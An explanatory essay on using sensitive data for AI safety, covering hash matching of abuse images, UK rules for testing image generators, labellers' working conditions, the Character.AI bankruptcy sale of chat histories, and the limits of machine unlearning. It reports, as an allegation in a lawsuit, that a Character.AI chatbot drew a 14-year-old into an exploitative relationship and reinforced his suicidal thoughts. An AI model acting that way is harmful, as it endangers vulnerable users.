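The charity also wants research ethics boards to ask where training data comes from. Boards often treat public data as low-risk, as the University of Maryland's did when it classed the university's Reddit dataset as exempt research. A board that treated NudeNet the same way would have had no reason to inspect its contents.

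### How hash matching works

Platforms can recognise a known abuse image without having a copy of it. An organisation that lawfully holds the image computes a short code from it, called a hash, and shares only the hash. The platform computes the same kind of hash for each upload and looks for a match.

A simple method shrinks the picture to eight rows of nine grey squares, then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. The result is 8 × 8 = 64 ones and zeros. If someone resizes the picture, the code hardly changes, whereas the codes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half their positions. The platform treats two pictures as the same if

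d(h₁, h₂) ≤ t,

where h₁ and h₂ are the codes, d is the number of positions in which they differ, and t is a limit the platform chooses.

Suppose t is 10. If each position were as random as a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. But if a platform compared every upload with a list of a million codes, about one innocent picture in 100 would match something. Real systems therefore use longer codes.

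UK police keep the images they find in the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of unique files. Border officers can scan a phone for these files in about 15 seconds, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law. The officer gets an alert but doesn't see the picture. This spares survivors from having another stranger look at them, although someone had to view each image before adding it to the database.

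The scan misses anything that isn't in the database, such as a photograph an abuser took last week. AI has made this gap more serious because an image generator can produce a new picture every time. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that assesses reports of abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government's factsheet gives this as a 26,385% increase, which implies about 13 the year before.

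Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, now wants platforms to use both methods. Its new rules will extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Large platforms will also have to look for previously unseen abuse material, but only in content that users share publicly, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. Ofcom finalised the rules on 16 November 2026, and they will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

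### Who may hold the examples

To find new material, a platform needs a classifier trained on examples. Developers can partly avoid using abuse images by training one model to detect nudity and another to estimate age, both on lawful pictures. The combination may flag a toddler in a paddling pool and miss abuse in which the child is clothed. A classifier trained on real abuse images should do better on both kinds of case.

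Few developers can lawfully assemble a training set of abuse images. Making, possessing or distributing these images is a crime in the UK, with defences for work such as preventing and investigating crime. A start-up that collected them to build a detector would risk prosecution. It could instead send its training software to an organisation with permission to hold the images, and get back only the finished classifier. A secure enclave for transcripts works the same way, but developers have a much stronger reason to accept the arrangement for abuse images because of the criminal law.

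Besides protecting survivors' privacy, the restriction makes the images harder to misuse. Images that could train a detector can also train a generator, and offenders have used them this way. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models that generated images of 128 named victims of abuse. Survivors' transcripts could be misused similarly, because a developer who wanted people to depend on a chatbot could learn from the replies that made survivors dependent.

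### Permission to test image generators

Testing an image generator does not require any survivor's image. The tester asks the model for illegal material and checks whether it refuses. But if the model complies, the tester may have committed an offence by producing the picture.

Hanson (2025), writing for the UK government in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, said that companies that wanted to test their models in this way were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk", so they couldn't find out when their safeguards failed. The government proposed a defence for authorised testers, which is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

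Since 29 June 2026, the section has let a minister make regulations that give approved testers a defence, but Parliament has to approve the regulations first. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and suspend a tester's authorisation. A company not authorised under such regulations faces the same legal risk as before.

The UK government has said it could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to carry out these tests (UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The Act doesn't require testing, so a careless developer can skip it. Some campaigners told the BBC that more needed to be done.

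The measure covers more than pictures. Hanson's letter mentions grooming advice as an example of what testers could look for, which would apply to an ordinary chatbot. But the Act's list of offences does not include encouraging suicide or self-harm. The Act also defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create illegal material, so it gives no general permission to collect abuse images and train a detector on them.

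Lawmakers have thus treated testing and training as separate activities that need separate permission. OpenAI's account setting still covers both at once.

### What survivors have asked for

Survivors seem to have published very little about whether developers may train detectors on images of their abuse, and other people have usually spoken for them. In 2023, Stanford researchers reported more than 3,200 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. A Canadian charity helped confirm over 1,000 of them. Lloyd Richardson, the charity's director of technology, called the discovery "another slap in the face to victims" (CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023)). He was talking about a dataset used to generate images, and a survivor might feel differently about one used to detect abuse.

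Survivors have publicly disagreed about the related question of scanning people's devices and messages. In 2021 Apple announced a system to detect known abuse images on users' devices, but it shelved the system the next year after privacy objections. Survivors whose images were still circulating sued the company in 2024 for abandoning it. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner who was abused as a child, opposes scanning private messages because, he argues, survivors depend on confidential communication to find help and report what happened to them.

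Both positions make sense. A woman who knows that strangers are still trading pictures of her has a strong interest in any tool that finds them, while a man who has told only one friend about his abuse may badly want that conversation kept private. Neither position settles whether a developer may train on the images. Someone who supports hash matching because it keeps more people from seeing the pictures of her could reasonably object to a training set, since engineers would have to look at the pictures to sort and label them.

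Anyone building an archive of chatbot transcripts should expect similar disagreement. The Human Line Project can tell researchers what many of its members want, but its support for a particular use wouldn't mean that each member had consented.

### The workers who labelled text for OpenAI

Classifiers for text need labelled examples too, and people have to read them. Billy Perrigo described this work in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a *Time* investigation from January 2023. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in detail. Workers labelled the passages by type of content, and OpenAI used the labels to train a toxicity classifier that became part of ChatGPT's safeguards.

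The labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts. Workers told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama disputed this, saying they had to read 70 passages and could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

Even Sama's figure is high compared with the 50 notes that volunteers in the suicide-note project labelled at their own pace in the main task. By the workers' account, a labeller in Kenya read three to five times that many passages in one day.

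All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a man abusing an animal in front of a child. Sama offered counselling, but the workers found it unhelpful and said that pressure to be productive made sessions rare. Sama replied that workers could see a counsellor at any time. Four interviews are too few to establish how common the harm was, and those who suffered most may have been more willing to talk to a reporter. But the workers' accounts are consistent with those of the research assistants who processed hospital records of self-harm and felt unprepared for what they read.

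OpenAI's classifier was meant to protect ChatGPT's users from toxic text, and it probably did. But low-paid labellers had to read the text first, so the project moved part of the harm from users to them.

Sama also collected images for OpenAI in a separate project, and its records indicated that some showed child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. A developer can evidently acquire illegal material through a misunderstanding with a contractor, even if it does not gather images from the web as NudeNet's compiler did.

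Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop working with sensitive content, which ended its staff's exposure to the material, but some of them lost their jobs. That July, former moderators petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the industry's working conditions. The UK government wants its planned group of experts on AI and child safety to support the wellbeing of researchers who test models for abuse material, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). This sensible precaution would protect authorised testers in Britain, but not an outsourcing company's labellers abroad.

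The largest change is that language models now do much of the labelling. In the Stanford archive, for example, people checked only about one in 700 of the messages that Gemini labelled. Human reviewers therefore read much less harmful material, but they still read the most disturbing messages, because those about suicide and violence most need checking. OpenAI also still pays contractors to read users' conversations.

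If an archive of survivors' transcripts hires labellers, it should tell applicants what they will read, pay them by the hour rather than by the message, and budget for fewer messages per shift than a company would like. These measures would make a labelled dataset more expensive, but without them the labellers' health suffers.

### Where chatbot transcripts differ

Possessing a chatbot transcript is generally legal, so universities can hold transcripts and independent researchers can check one another's labels, which very few people can do with abuse images. It also means the law does little to stop careless collection. Anyone can download the Raine complaint and train on it, so an archive has to rely on contracts and secure enclaves for the protection that criminal law gives abuse images.

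Developers can also train a model on a clinician's correction of a harmful chatbot reply instead of the reply itself. An abuse image has no corrected version, so a model can learn from it only what abuse looks like.

Consent is also easier to get for transcripts. The Canadian charity linked only about one in six of the harmful NudeNet images to identified or known victims, so for the rest there may be nobody to ask. Even an identified survivor might find the request distressing. People who donate transcripts have come forward on their own, although third parties such as Ruth have had no more say than the people in NudeNet.

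Hash matching works poorly on chatbot replies because their harm depends on context. "I'm proud of you" is kind to someone who has passed a driving test but dangerous to someone who has just stopped taking medication, and its hash would be the same in both cases. A safeguard for delusional spirals needs a classifier that processes the surrounding conversation, and such classifiers are less reliable than the tools for detecting abuse images. When Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically, it said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images.

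Hashes could still help survivors find copies of their words. A single hash of a whole transcript would no longer match if anyone changed a comma, but an archive could hash every run of 50 consecutive words. A 200-word message contains 151 such runs. Changing one word affects at most 50 of them, so at least 101 would still match. The archive could give these hashes to AI companies, which would delete matching passages from their training text without receiving the transcript.

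This would be especially useful when a survivor's words have already appeared in a newspaper or court filing. The method would have to run before training, and it would miss paraphrases. Including short or predictable passages would be unsafe because someone could guess the words and check the guess against the code.

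## The sale of Character.AI's chat histories and the limits of deletion

Hashes could help a company find and delete a survivor's words before it trains a model on them. Deletion is much harder after training, and by then another company may own both the words and the model. This could soon happen at Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm they blamed on its chatbots, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. In one case, Megan Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son, Sewell Setzer III, into a sexually exploitative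 relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he died by suicide at 14. The case was settled, but it's still unclear whether the company kept his chats or trained its models on them, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

### What is for sale

Character.AI wants to sell its app, brand and AI models together with users' chat histories. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. According to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026), children had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

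The data also include risk scores that Character.AI assigned to users it had flagged. A classifier that detects suicidal messages creates a similar record, which could be as sensitive as the conversation. A company that runs such a classifier should delete the scores once they have served their purpose.

In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. The terms proposed at the time would not have required the buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). The states wanted the court to exclude at least children's chats and other sensitive data.

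Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed less than three weeks earlier, won the auction on 1 December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI had tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. The winning bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without the chat histories.

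In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chats. It said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the judge could still add conditions or block the transfer of user data.

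Excluding minors' accounts would meet one of the states' demands, though perhaps only partly. The states object to selling anything a user wrote as a minor, but Character.AI's announcement refers only to the accounts of "under-18 users". The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, so some of the teenagers who had those chats are now adults, and their accounts may not be excluded. The exclusion would also miss children who gave a false age. The buyer would still get the AI models, even if Character.AI had trained them on minors' chats.

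### Whether the buyer must keep the old promises

Users had received conflicting promises. The Character.AI chatbot told people who asked that it wouldn't share their conversations without "explicit permission". The privacy policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

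Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a buyer would inherit the old policy but could change it if users consented, perhaps in return for some incentive. The contract signed in November gave users less protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's assurances about privacy and consent would expire when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after that. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". These terms date from before the auction, when the bid was $10 million, so the final ones may differ. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but users need the court's order to include that commitment so that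 someone can enforce it.

Under section 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code, if a company's policy forbids transferring personal data to outsiders, a sale of that data must either be consistent with the policy or go through a stricter review. In that review, an independent privacy ombudsman advises the court, which must consider whether the sale would break other laws. A company that reserved the right to sell its users' data can therefore have an easier time selling it than one that promised not to. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), but the US Trustee appointed one on 18 November.

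A bankruptcy sale can preserve customers' privacy protections. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the non-profit that bought it agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

### A donation agreement that survives a sale

An archive of survivors' transcripts should therefore promise, without exceptions, never to sell or transfer them for any purpose the donor has not approved. The agreement should bind any successor, and the archive should not be able to change it without asking each donor. Crisis Text Line dropped its promise of no commercial use even though its ownership had not changed, so a clause covering only changes of ownership would not be enough.

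A contract between the archive and its donors may still fail if the archive goes bankrupt. Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims and interests, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In a similar sale of the archive's assets, a court might treat a donor's rights under the contract as one of those claims. The transcripts would be safer if donors kept ownership and the archive only held them on the donors' behalf. The archive could also encrypt the transcripts and leave the key with a university or another independent body, so that a buyer of its computers could not read them.

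The agreement should also say what happens if the archive closes. Suppose the man with the number plates gives his transcript to a small charity that runs out of money four years later. The charity could name a successor in advance, then write to the man before transferring the transcript and delete it if he doesn't reply within three months. By contrast, if the judge approves the Character.AI sale, users' chats could move without any reply from them. To let the man decide, the charity would need to keep his contact details, separately from the transcript, which slightly raises the risk of re-identification.

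Finally, the archive needs to record everyone who receives each transcript and every model trained on it. According to court filings that Jones describes, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. Without such records, a donor who withdraws can't find out who has their transcript or which models were trained on it.

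### Removing a transcript from a trained model

An archive can remove the man's transcript by deleting the file and its backups, but a model trained on it has no corresponding file to delete, because training made small changes to many weights that other people's data also changed.

The only sure way to remove a transcript's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it. This is practical for a small fine-tuned model if the developer has kept the version from before fine-tuning. But the developer also has to repeat every later training step, so it makes sense to train on donated transcripts last. Retraining a large chatbot from the beginning because one person has withdrawn is hardly realistic.

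Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to make retraining cheaper. The developer splits the data into S parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. When one donor withdraws, only the model trained on that donor's part needs retraining. If k donors withdraw and the developer had assigned them at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

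S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ].

With ten parts and five withdrawals, about 4.1 models would need retraining on average, each on only a tenth of the data. Splitting the data this way works better for a suicide classifier, whose separate models can vote on a label, than for a chatbot, since ten models can't easily vote on a paragraph. It also needs many donors. If the data from the 18 people behind DelusionEval were split into ten parts, each part would cover about two people, too few to train anything useful.

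Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the finished model. A simple version minimises

L = −L(withdrawn) + λL(kept),

where each L on the right is the ordinary training loss on that text and λ sets how strongly the developer protects the rest of the model's abilities. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the withdrawn transcript.

Unlearning can easily remove too much. A model that had never processed the man's transcript might still give "ready" a probability of 0.2 after "she is not", because the phrase is common. Unlearning should return the model to about 0.2. If it drives the probability almost to zero, the model has lost some ordinary English, and the unusually low probability might reveal what the developer removed.

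Tests have found that information meant to be removed often remains in the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by rounding their weights to four bits, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.

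*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested a more deliberate attack. It retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about other removed facts that nobody could have guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Someone with a few of a survivor's published messages might similarly recover unpublished ones. However, these experiments tested factual knowledge, and nobody seems to have tried the attack with chatbot transcripts.

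A more robust method saves less money. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first applied ordinary unlearning, then trained a partly scrambled copy of the model to imitate the result. The copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. This improves on retraining but is still far too expensive for a company to repeat whenever a donor changes their mind.

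A developer who only wants to stop a public chatbot from printing Ruth's name could filter its replies. This may protect her from most strangers, but it doesn't remove anything from the model, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

### What the law can require

Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data special protection, so anyone who wants to use them needs a specific justification, such as explicit consent. The man's messages about his sleeplessness and his sister's wish that he see a doctor would very probably count as health data. Another justification is that the person has "manifestly made public" the data, so a survivor who tells a newspaper everything may lose some of this protection. Ruth would keep hers because she published nothing.

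Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, including when they withdraw consent and the holder has no other legal ground for keeping the data. It makes an exception for scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. A university could conceivably use this exception to refuse a donor's request. An archive that tells donors they can withdraw at any time should waive the exception in its donor agreement.

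Whether erasure extends to a trained model depends on what the model contains. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the affected data or, where that isn't enough, the model itself. A company that takes over a model should also check whether the original developer trained it lawfully, and it would be sensible for any buyer of Character.AI to do so.

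US regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the photo app Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Its 2021 order required Everalbum to delete models and algorithms built with the biometric data it had collected. In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with data that their weight-loss app had collected from children under 13 without proper parental consent.

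The states cite these orders in the Character.AI case and have asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, as Jones reports. If the judge agreed, the buyer might lose much of what it is paying for. That possible loss makes the request harder to grant, but it also gives companies a strong reason to get permission before they train models on such data.

A survivor who gave valid consent and later regretted it couldn't rely on such an order. The FTC acted because the companies had obtained or used the data improperly, but withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. The survivor's best protection is a term in the donation agreement stating which models the developer will retrain, and by when.

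Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users deleted themselves. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to retain some of what it had already saved. OpenAI could therefore have kept a conversation about suicide that a user deleted that summer.

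Some families need the chats preserved. If Character.AI deleted every minor's chats before the sale, it would protect those users' privacy but might destroy the only evidence of what a chatbot told a child who later died. The company did not explain in its announcement what would happen to the accounts it leaves out of the sale. The court could have an independent custodian hold the chats from those accounts for the families and for pending cases, and forbid anyone to train on them.

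### Which uses a survivor can undo

| Use of the transcript | What the developer must do after a withdrawal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it to write a rule | Delete the file | The rule, without the survivor's words |
| Private replay test | Drop the excerpts and recalculate the scores | Scores already published |
| Dataset shared with researchers | Ask every recipient to delete it | Copies that a recipient keeps |
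| Classifier | Retrain without it | Older versions still in use |
| Fine-tuned chatbot | Return to an earlier version and repeat all later training | Downloaded weights, and models trained on its replies |
| General training text | Retrain from the beginning | Almost everything, because few companies would pay for this |

A replay test loses little when one participant withdraws. DelusionEval's main comparisons kept their direction whichever participant the researchers left out.

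The consent form for training should give a date after which the developer can no longer remove a transcript's influence from the model. A survivor who donates soon after recovering may feel differently once a new employer or partner could read about the episode. The developer could use the transcript only for testing during the first year, then ask again before training on it. If the survivor has changed their mind by then, the developer only has to delete the file.
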